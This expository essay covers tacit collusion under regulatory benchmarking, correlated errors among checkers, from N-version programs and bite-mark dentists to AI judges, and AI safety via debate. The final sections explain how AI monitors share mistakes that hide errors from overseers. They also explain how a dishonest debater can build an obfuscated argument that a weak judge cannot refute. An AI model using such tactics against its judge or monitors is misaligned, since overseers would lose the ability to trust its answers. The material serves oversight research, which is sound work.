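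Each company is then tempted to cheat by cutting its own cost. Under the strict rule, company A can still sell at 20 as long as B's cost stays at 20, so A earns the most, 544, by cutting its cost to 8. Under the averaging rule, A's cut also lowers A's price, so A earns the most, 441, by cutting its cost to 13.4, which gives a price of 16.7.

Suppose that B responds to any cheating by competing in every later round. A must weigh a single gain against a loss that never ends. Write C for what a company earns in a round of collusion, D for what it earns by cheating and N for what it earns when both compete. Let r be the discount rate, so that A values £1 now as much as £(1 + r) in the next round. A loss of C − N in every later round is then worth (C − N)/r today, and A will keep colluding if

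D − C ≤ (C − N) / r, or r ≤ (C − N) / (D − C)

Potters and colleagues take this measure from work that James Friedman published in 1971. It gives a different limit for each rule:

| | Strict rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating once, D − C | 544 − 400 = 144 | 441 − 400 = 41 |
| Loss in each later round, C − N | 400 − 144 = 256 | 400 − 353 = 47 |
| Highest discount rate that sustains collusion | 1.78 | 1.14 |

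The strict rule makes cheating about three and a half times as profitable, but it also makes the punishment more than five times as severe. Companies that compete under the strict rule earn very little, so they have a lot to lose if collusion breaks down. The strict rule is therefore easier to collude against when the companies meet repeatedly, even though it works better in a single round. Potters and colleagues report that this holds whenever demand and the marginal value of slack are both linear, as they are here.

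Both limits are high. A company that discounts money at 10% a year has a discount rate of 0.61 over the five years between two price reviews, so it could sustain collusion under either rule even if it could respond to cheating only at the next review. Collusion would fail only if the company discounted money at more than about 16% a year under the averaging rule, or about 23% under the strict one.

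The condition shows that collusion can last, but companies may not reach it, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. Economists have therefore turned to experiments.

### Fifty rounds without talking

Potters and colleagues had 58 students at Tilburg University play the roles of the two companies for money. They put 16 pairs under the strict rule and 13 under the averaging rule, and kept each pair together for 50 rounds. The students could not talk to each other. But once both had chosen a cost, the computer showed them the highest price they could charge, and each could use it to work out the other's cost.

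Although the students knew that round 50 was the last, many pairs colluded until near the end. Costs then fell, more sharply under the strict rule, where cheating pays more. In theory, knowing the last round should have prevented collusion from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in round 50, so both players should cheat then. That leaves them nothing to lose by cheating in round 49, and so on back to the first round.

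The average cost began at about 13 in both groups. It had reached 18.4 by round 40 under the strict rule, and it peaked at 16.8 in round 47 under the averaging rule. Hardly anyone under the strict rule chose the competitive cost of 4.

| | Strict rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds in which both chose 20 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Pairs that never both chose 20 | 19% | over 60% |
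| Welfare in theory, if companies compete | 100% | 91% |
| Welfare in the experiment | 76% | 88% |

Welfare here is the total benefit to customers and companies as a share of the most they could have. Full collusion would give 73%, only slightly less than the strict rule did. (These percentages fit the example if customers' benefits count only up to a price of 25, the highest in the experiment. Counting all of customers' surplus, as in the earlier comparison of pricing rules, would give about 85% and 93%.) Under both rules, the companies earned 87% of what they would have earned from full collusion. They could have earned about that much by competing under the averaging rule, but competing under the strict rule would have earned them 36%.

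The students moved towards each other's costs instead of following the all-or-nothing strategy in the theory. The player with the lower cost usually raised it in the next round, by 2.7 on average under the strict rule and 1.3 under the averaging rule. The player with the higher cost tended to lower it.

Potters and colleagues suggest that the strict rule may make it easier to send a signal. When A raises its cost under that rule, only B's price goes up, so B can read the move as an invitation to cooperate. Under the averaging rule, A's own price goes up too, and B can't tell whether A is being cooperative or greedy. They didn't test this explanation separately.

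### Adding a chat window

In the experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, the strict rule did better. Before every round, participants could discuss anything in an anonymous chat, and after the round they saw the cost each group member had chosen. The game lasted at least 20 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The chat made this closer to an open cartel than to tacit collusion, but participants couldn't pay each other or enforce a promise, so anyone who kept to an agreement did so because of what the others might do later.

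One part of the experiment involved 132 students and the other 423, with some pairs counted in both. In the smaller part, one company was twice the size of the other. Under the best-practice yardstick, which pays every company the cost of the cheapest, both companies chose a cost of 12, the level managers like best, in 92% of rounds. Dijkstra and colleagues count this as full collusion, but the companies didn't need to collude. When both have the same cost, neither gains by cutting its own alone, so a high cost can last at any discount rate.

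The larger part compared the strict rule with an average weighted by company size. Lower prices are better for customers, and full collusion gives a price of 12:

| Relative sizes | Rounds of full collusion, strict | Rounds of full collusion, averaging | Price, strict | Price, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 73.8% | 56.2% | 10.73 | 10.32 |
| 2 : 1 | 56.1% | 43.4% | 9.80 | 10.76 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 62.8% | 71.7% | 10.48 | 11.00 |
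| 2 : 1 : 1 | 26.3% | 58.1% | 8.45 | 10.04 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 | 44.0% | 34.4% | 9.06 | 9.48 |
| All groups | 52.8% | 52.8% | 9.71 | 10.32 |

Overall, the companies colluded equally often under both rules. The strict rule was cheaper for customers because prices in rounds without collusion averaged 7.29, compared with 8.61 under averaging. With these prices, and if collusion under averaging stayed at 52.8% of rounds, the strict rule would remain cheaper until companies colluded under it in about two thirds of rounds. The overall price difference is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for the strict rule is fairly weak.

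The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Potters and colleagues studied only pairs of equal companies, and in the table's row for such pairs, the strict rule again produced more collusion and higher prices, though neither difference was significant. The strict rule's advantage comes from groups with three companies or with companies of different sizes.

The payoffs differed too. In Dijkstra and colleagues' game, customers buy the same amount at any price. Between two equal companies, the strict rule then gives a gain from cheating of 6 and a later loss of 6 per round, while under averaging both are 1.5. The ratio is the same, so neither rule should be easier to collude against. (This ignores a small complication, which is that participants couldn't choose a cost below 1.)

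Talking probably mattered as well. If the strict rule helps silent players mainly by making their signals clear, chat removes that advantage, because players under either rule can propose a cost of 12. But none of the experiments here changed only the chat, so they don't show how much of the difference it explains.

### Unequal companies and larger groups

Companies of different sizes colluded less. Under the averaging rule, groups of equal-sized companies colluded fully in 64% of rounds, and groups of different-sized companies in 45%. Under the strict rule, the figures were 68% and 43%.

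Theory explains part of this. In the pair where A is twice B's size, each company earns 6 per unit of output if they collude. If they compete under the weighted average, A's cost is 8, B's is 4 and the price is 6.67, so B profits from A's slackness. A then earns only 4 per unit, but B still earns 6. B therefore loses nothing when collusion breaks down, and A has no way to punish B. According to the condition, these companies can't sustain collusion at any positive discount rate.

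They still colluded in 43% of rounds. The theory also doesn't explain why inequality reduced collusion under the strict rule, where company size doesn't affect the condition. Participants may have found it harder to settle on one cost when their positions differed. Resentment over unequal earnings is an unlikely reason, because the researchers set exchange rates so that full collusion would pay everybody the same.

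The effect of the number of companies is less clear. As the number grows, the averaging rule becomes more like the strict one. In Potters and colleagues' example, the highest discount rate that sustains collusion under averaging rises from 1.14 with two companies to about 1.66 with sixteen, close to the strict rule's 1.78. Adding companies therefore strengthens the incentive to collude, but it also means more people have to coordinate.

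In the experiment with chat, the incentive may have mattered more, at least under the averaging rule, where three equal companies colluded more often than two. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) conclude in *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* that a larger number of equal companies may make collusion easier, and that this effect was stronger in the laboratory than in their model. Under the strict rule, however, three companies colluded less often than two. Having more companies seems to be a bigger obstacle when they can't communicate. Dijkstra and colleagues allowed chat partly because earlier experiments had found that more than two players struggle to collude without it.

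This complicates the case against mergers between regulated companies. If two of three equal companies merge, one of the two remaining companies is twice the size of the other. In the table, that change goes with less collusion and slightly lower prices under both rules. The price differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment leaves out the damage that mergers do to the regulator's statistical models. Still, a merger that makes the remaining companies less alike may make it harder for them to collude.

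### Fruit pickers who could see each other

People also hold back together outside the laboratory, and in much larger groups. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, studied 142 seasonal workers on a British fruit farm in 2002. For the first 54 days of the data, the farm paid them by comparison with their peers:

hourly pay = fixed hourly amount × (own output / average output in the field)

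The managers had chosen this scheme because it removed the effects of weather and field conditions, which is the usual reason for relative pay. But it also meant that if everyone picked a third more slowly, everyone's pay would stay the same. A worker who picked faster raised the average and so lowered everyone else's pay.

The managers thought output was too low, so they switched without warning to piece rates, a price per kilogram fixed in advance, for the remaining 54 days. Average output rose 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilograms an hour. After allowing for differences between workers and fields, the researchers estimated the increase at 50% or more. The quality of the picking didn't suffer. The farm paid less per kilogram, so workers' average daily pay barely changed and the farm gained most of the benefit.

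All the fields changed schemes on the same day, so something else could have raised output then. But the increase remained when the researchers compared only the ten days on either side of the change, and when they looked only at the two largest fields, which were next to each other and grew the same variety. Workers who arrived after the change showed no similar jump when they reached the level of picking experience that the earlier workers had on the day of the change.

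Self-interest alone can't explain such a large difference. In a group of 40, about the average size on the farm, one worker has so little effect on the average that a purely selfish one would work only about 1% less hard under relative pay than under piece rates. Output under relative pay was in fact 37% lower, though still higher than if the workers had done what was best for the group. The researchers estimate that the average worker gave roughly twice as much weight to their own benefit as to that of all their co-workers.

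Under relative pay, workers held back more when more of their friends were in the field, especially in smaller groups, but friends made no difference under piece rates. After adjusting for experience and the state of the fields, output also declined over time under relative pay but showed no trend under piece rates. Costs in the Tilburg experiment drifted similarly, as if people needed time to learn how far the others would go along.

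*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, the version published in 2005, found that workers took account of the harm to others only when they could monitor their co-workers and be monitored by them. This rules out pure altruism, which wouldn't depend on whether anybody was watching, and fits a group whose members expect others to respond to what they do. These workers also lived together on the farm, so a fast picker would have had to face the others in the evening.

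Collusion is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to notice. The condition for collusion assumes that the others notice after one round. If they need two, a cheat collects the gain twice before being punished, and the highest discount rate that sustains collusion falls from 1.78 to 0.67 under the strict rule and from 1.14 to 0.46 under the averaging rule. A farm can make collusion harder by separating friends or spreading workers out. A regulator has more difficulty, because publishing each company's costs lets outsiders check the benchmark but also shows the companies whether their peers are holding back.

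### Making honesty more tempting

The same condition applies when companies coordinate what they report instead of what they spend. In *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, Chong and Huet (2006) examine two companies whose actual costs are always identical. If their reports differ, the regulator knows that the company claiming high costs is lying.

Suppose costs are equally likely to be low or high at each review, and companies A and B each gain £20 million if both claim high costs when costs are low. A fine for the liar, however large, does not break up this collusion, because if B is going to claim high costs, A gives up £20 million by telling the truth, and B pays the fine.

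A reward for the company that tells the truth works better, because it raises the gain from betraying the other company. In a single review, a reward above £20 million would be enough. With repeated reviews, A must also consider the false claims it could make in future, worth an average of £10 million per review. At a discount rate of 0.61, those future gains are worth about £16 million today, so the reward must exceed £36 million.

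The reward also has an upper limit, since a company with high costs could claim low ones to collect it. If meeting the low-cost target would cost such a company £30 million, a reward of £36 million would make that lie profitable. Chong and Huet accept that a large enough reward may be unrealistic.

A regulator could make collusion harder by having companies bid for each regional monopoly for a fixed term. When the bidding opens, a company that has been colluding can try to win both regions and keep all the profits. Neither company can trust the other to stay out, so it is harder for them to collude between auctions. In one model, this works if the terms are long enough and the companies are moderately patient. Very impatient companies find it easier to share out the regions, and bidding may then help them collude.

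## Shared mistakes without collusion

Experts can also agree on something false without colluding. How often this happens depends on how often each expert is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Mistakes that overlap in this way are called correlated errors. Researchers have measured them in computer programs since the 1980s and, more recently, in hundreds of AI models.

### The false-agreement formula

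Suppose a principal asks two checkers about a series of claims and acts on every claim that both accept. The danger is false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim.

Consider only the false claims. Let E<sub>1</sub> be 1 when checker 1 accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let E<sub>2</sub> be the same for checker 2. The averages of E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. The product E<sub>1</sub>E<sub>2</sub> is 1 only if both accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation, r, times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

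false agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + r √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study AI models that check each other. It also points out that the rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of the two checkers' error rates, since both have to make the mistake.

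If the checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.22:

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of the better checker's mistakes that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | none |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between the checkers' errors makes false agreement five times as common here as it would be if their errors were independent. The correlation can't rise above 0.69 in this case, because two checkers with different error rates can't make exactly the same set of mistakes. At 0.69, the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one misses, but a principal who reads that figure on a scale that runs to 1 might think the checkers still correct each other a little.

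Correlation between errors matters more as the checkers improve. If each checker accepts only 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept one false claim in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about one in 330.

### How many votes a panel is worth

For a larger panel, it is easier to ask how many independent experts would be equally informative. If n experts' errors each have variance V and every pair has correlation r, the average of their errors has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average for m independent experts has variance V/m. The two are equal when

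m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the panel's effective number of independent votes. With a correlation r of 0.3, two experts are worth 1.5 votes and ten are worth 2.7. However many experts join, the panel can't be worth more than 1/r votes, which is 3.3 here.

The formula uses only the correlations between pairs, which leave out something important about larger groups. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't reveal how often everyone is wrong at once. A small example shows why. Three experts, A, B and C, answer two tests of four yes-or-no questions:

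| | Wrong on test 1 | Wrong on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| Question 2 | A | B and C |
| Question 3 | B | A and C |
| Question 4 | C | A and B |

On both tests, each expert gets two questions wrong and each pair shares one mistake, so every correlation is zero and the formula gives three full votes. But the majority is right on three of the four questions on test 1 and only one on test 2. All three experts get question 1 wrong on test 1, while at least one expert is right on every question on test 2.

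### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have a practical reason to care whether mistakes are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on huge numbers of cases and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed.

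For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

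The programs were very reliable. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have had none in common. The correlation between their errors is 0.59, the highest possible with these failure rates. Comparing their outputs could have exposed the Virginia program's mistakes only when the two programs got different parts of the output wrong.

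About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but matters when a computer rounds the numbers. The student programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

That suggests why separate work doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Suppose two programmers have no influence on each other, and 10% of inputs are hard. Each program has an even chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on an easy one, so it fails on 5% of all inputs. Both programs fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

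Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one fairly small program and didn't show that voting was useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and the programs from 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three,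 although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but 218 of the original average of 387 came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two better programs can outvote. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes. Of all possible groups of three, 32% failed at least once, and those groups failed 416 times on average, about as often as faulty programs other than the very bad one did alone.

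### Six dentists and a bite mark

In 1982 an intruder in Newport News, Virginia, killed a man and raped and bit his wife. A jury convicted a sailor, Keith Harward, mainly on the evidence of two forensic dentists who said his teeth matched the bite marks. One called it a "practical impossibility" that anyone else had made them, according to a Justice Department account of the testimony.

Harward's lawyers consulted a dentist of their own before each of his two trials, and both dentists agreed with the prosecution. If they had leaned towards the side that hired them, as some expert witnesses do, they would have found reasons to doubt the match. In all, six dentists linked Harward to the crime, according to Innocence Project's *Keith Allen Harward*. He spent 33 years in prison before DNA tests identified another sailor from the same ship.

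The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) later reviewed more than 400 publications on bite mark analysis. It found no adequate support for three assumptions behind the method: that the patterns of people's front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks. A defence dentist who relied on the same assumptions was therefore a poor check on a prosecution dentist, even if he was independent of the prosecution.

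The shared method may not fully explain why all six agreed. NIST cites a study in which examiners often disagreed about whether an injury was even a bite mark. The Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023) reports that two dentists in Harward's case excluded him at first but changed their minds after two leading specialists identified him. Those two opinions added little to what the specialists had said. A court that treated the six dentists' opinions as independent would have overestimated the evidence even if the method had been sound.

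### Better models share more mistakes

AI models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

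This measure shows how often comparing two models' answers would miss an error when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often both are wrong, because it includes only questions that both got wrong. Models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

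Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore divided the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. They tested 130 models, comparing each only with similarly capable models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

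It is unclear why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They may have only hard questions left to get wrong, but this seems to explain little of the trend, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Overlapping training data could be another cause. Errors in the tests may also contribute, because when the official answer is wrong, accurate models will all appear to make the same mistake.

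Shared mistakes also distort the marks that models give each other. If a judge model would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark other models correct for giving the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. In a test by Goel and colleagues, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a version of the test with known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

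Forecasting errors seem to be even more closely correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models now, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

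The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much faulty reasoning the models share. Spiro measures each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro's finding that all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were to happen is better evidence of a shared bias.

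### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often use panels of AI models to grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes

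The majority of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. Kohli calculated that a majority of judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On two similar tests the panel did worse than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

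Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the judges' shared mistakes may have been reasonable interpretations. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two responses, a different task on which it was up to 93% accurate.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with different instructions. They were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. The errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving the same model new instructions.

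Chen found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between models predicted only 2.1%. The difference rests on a small number of problems, and mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking could explain some of it. If all 17 were marked correctly, though, no vote among these models could exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set.

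Even when one of the models has the right answer, the principal may not know which one to believe. On a mix of mostly easier questions, at least one of 15 models was right 96.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 92.3%. Chen tried four automatic methods for choosing which model to trust on each question, and none closed more than 9% of that gap.

### Pairing models from different families

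Choosing a checker from another company is a common precaution. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 models from five families, which judged whether claims in five datasets were true. Instead of relying only on the models' answers, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise true claims from a model's internal activity. They tried two kinds, called mass-mean and logistic:

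| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both kinds of probe, but false agreement fell slightly with one and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which raised those pairs' error rates.

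Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without those two families. With mass-mean probes, error rates were then about 21% for both kinds of pair, and mixing families reduced the correlation by 0.07. By the formula, that should reduce false agreement by only

0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 1.2 percentage points

and the measured drop was 0.9 points. With logistic probes there was no drop at all. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a principal can learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

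Accuracy had a larger effect. The probes produced less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no answers (9.1% for mass-mean probes against 13.3% for the answers, when both accepted the same number of claims). Nearly all of that improvement came from lower error rates, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

### What contradictions reveal

All these measurements require someone to know the right answers, and principals often don't. Gorbett and colleagues show that principals can still detect some shared mistakes by asking about pairs of claims where exactly one must be true.

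For example, one claim might be that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other that it is larger. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a principal can see this without doing the arithmetic. If two checkers both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the rate at which the checkers agree on false claims can't be lower.

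Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is 6%, but the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and it looks exactly like two correct verdicts.

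The verdicts alone can't show whether two checkers agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. If both wrongly say that sixty-one is larger, their verdicts are the same as if they were right. More unlabelled questions don't help unless the principal assumes something about the truth or about how the checkers make mistakes. Some methods estimate error rates from agreement by assuming independent errors, but these treat shared mistakes as correct answers. The only certain upper limit on how often both checkers accept a false claim is how often they both accept any claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

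The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on the checkers. The models' own answers often contradicted each other, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the floor detected between 30% and 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, it detected between 5% and 77%. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore hide its mistakes without removing them, and a floor near zero does not prove that two checkers are reliable. The method also fails if both claims in a pair are true.

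The floor measures how common shared mistakes are but misses the flips, so Gorbett and colleagues also looked for ways to choose which agreed claims to review. One method ranks claims by the confidence of the less confident probe, lowest first, and needs no further right answers once the probes are trained. With logistic probes, 23% of the most doubtful tenth of agreed claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. A detector trained on known shared mistakes sometimes did better than this ranking on the same kind of material, but did worse on new datasets.

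### Choosing between accuracy and diversity

A principal who can test checkers on known cases can use the formula to compare them. Suppose checker 1 accepts 10% of false claims, and the principal is considering four candidates for checker 2:

| False claims checker 2 accepts | Correlation with checker 1 | False agreement | Share of checker 1's mistakes it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% | 62% |
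| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 15% | 0.1 | 2.6% | 74% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.5% | 75% |

A fully independent checker that accepts a quarter of false claims catches as many of checker 1's mistakes as one that accepts only 5% but has a correlation of 0.3. This makes diversity look very valuable, but the table ignores true claims. A less accurate checker will probably reject more of those too, and somebody has to investigate each false alarm. (A checker that rejected everything would never produce false agreement.)

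Checkers with errors as independent as those in the last two rows are also hard to find. Among the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, changing model families reduced the average correlation by about 0.1 at most. In the second row, that reduction would lower false agreement from 2.5% to 1.8%. The principal could achieve the same result with a checker that accepts 3% of false claims instead of 5%, provided the correlation stayed at 0.3.

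That condition may not hold, since more accurate models tend to make more correlated mistakes. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If a new generation halves both error rates but raises the correlation to 0.5, the share of false claims that both accept falls only from 2.8% to 2.6%, because each checker now catches 47% of the other's mistakes instead of 72%.

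Diversity is most useful between candidates of similar quality. Chen found that among models with the same individual accuracy, a varied group did better than one with highly correlated errors. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learned more when the two had made different mistakes. Neither result justifies adding a poor model just for variety.

A principal should test models on cases that resemble the real work, because two models may share few mistakes in arithmetic but many in law. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another wrote, though they didn't test this. A principal can sometimes avoid shared mistakes by finding a checker that uses different evidence. A seventh dentist would probably not have helped Harward, but the DNA test did, because it didn't depend on anyone's ability to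 read a bite mark.

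## Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

When two checkers vote on a claim, the principal can't tell a shared mistake from a correct answer. If the checkers have to argue with each other, one of them may point out the mistake. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less able judge, either a person or a weaker AI system.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check unaided. It has five steps:

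1. Two debaters, A and B, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. In the original proposal they choose their own answers, but many later experiments assign them opposite ones.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both learn to make statements that win.

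The same model can play both sides. After training, it can answer questions without holding a debate.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, debate where the judge should go on holiday. A says Alaska and B says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. A objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters have narrowed the dispute to whether the passport will arrive in time.

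Irving and colleagues hope that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If they are right, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. They present this as a claim to test, since whether it holds depends on the judge and the subject.

### Finding one false number among a million

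A mathematical argument also supports the proposal. A judge who can only make quick checks can supervise a single expert on problems whose answers are quick to check, even if those answers are slow to find. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can in theory settle a much larger class of problems called PSPACE, which may take an astronomical number of steps to solve but only a manageable amount of memory.

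For example, suppose a water network has a million pipes and A claims that exactly 30,000 are failing, which B knows is wrong. A must say how many are failing in the northern half and how many in the southern half. If the total is false, at least one of these figures is false, and B points to a false one. A then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single pipe. The judge only has to do 20 simple additions and inspect that pipe.

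The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. In that test, the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest program, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

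The programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't forge them, so the experiment met Milgrom and Roberts's condition that evidence be verifiable.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the pipe example, B always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that A claims no pipe leaks. Both debaters know from flow data that one pipe leaks, but neither knows which, and the judge can't interpret the data. A says there is no leak in the north and no leak in the south. B knows one of these statements is false but has to guess which. If B guesses in every round, the debate will reach the leaking pipe about one time in a million. The rest of the time, the judge finds a sound pipe and A wins.

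The judge can't solve this by distrusting all such arguments. If no pipe leaked, an honest A would argue the same way, and a dishonest B could insist there was a leak somewhere. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated argument problem. They found it in debates between people about physics questions, after they had blocked several other tricks. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words, for example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued.

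They also describe how to build an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks claims that would probably be true if its answer were right, but that each have about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in a thousand. The opponent can therefore be almost certain that at least one claim is false without being able to say which one.

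The debaters can't always avoid the problem by writing out their whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

### Making the opponent state probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

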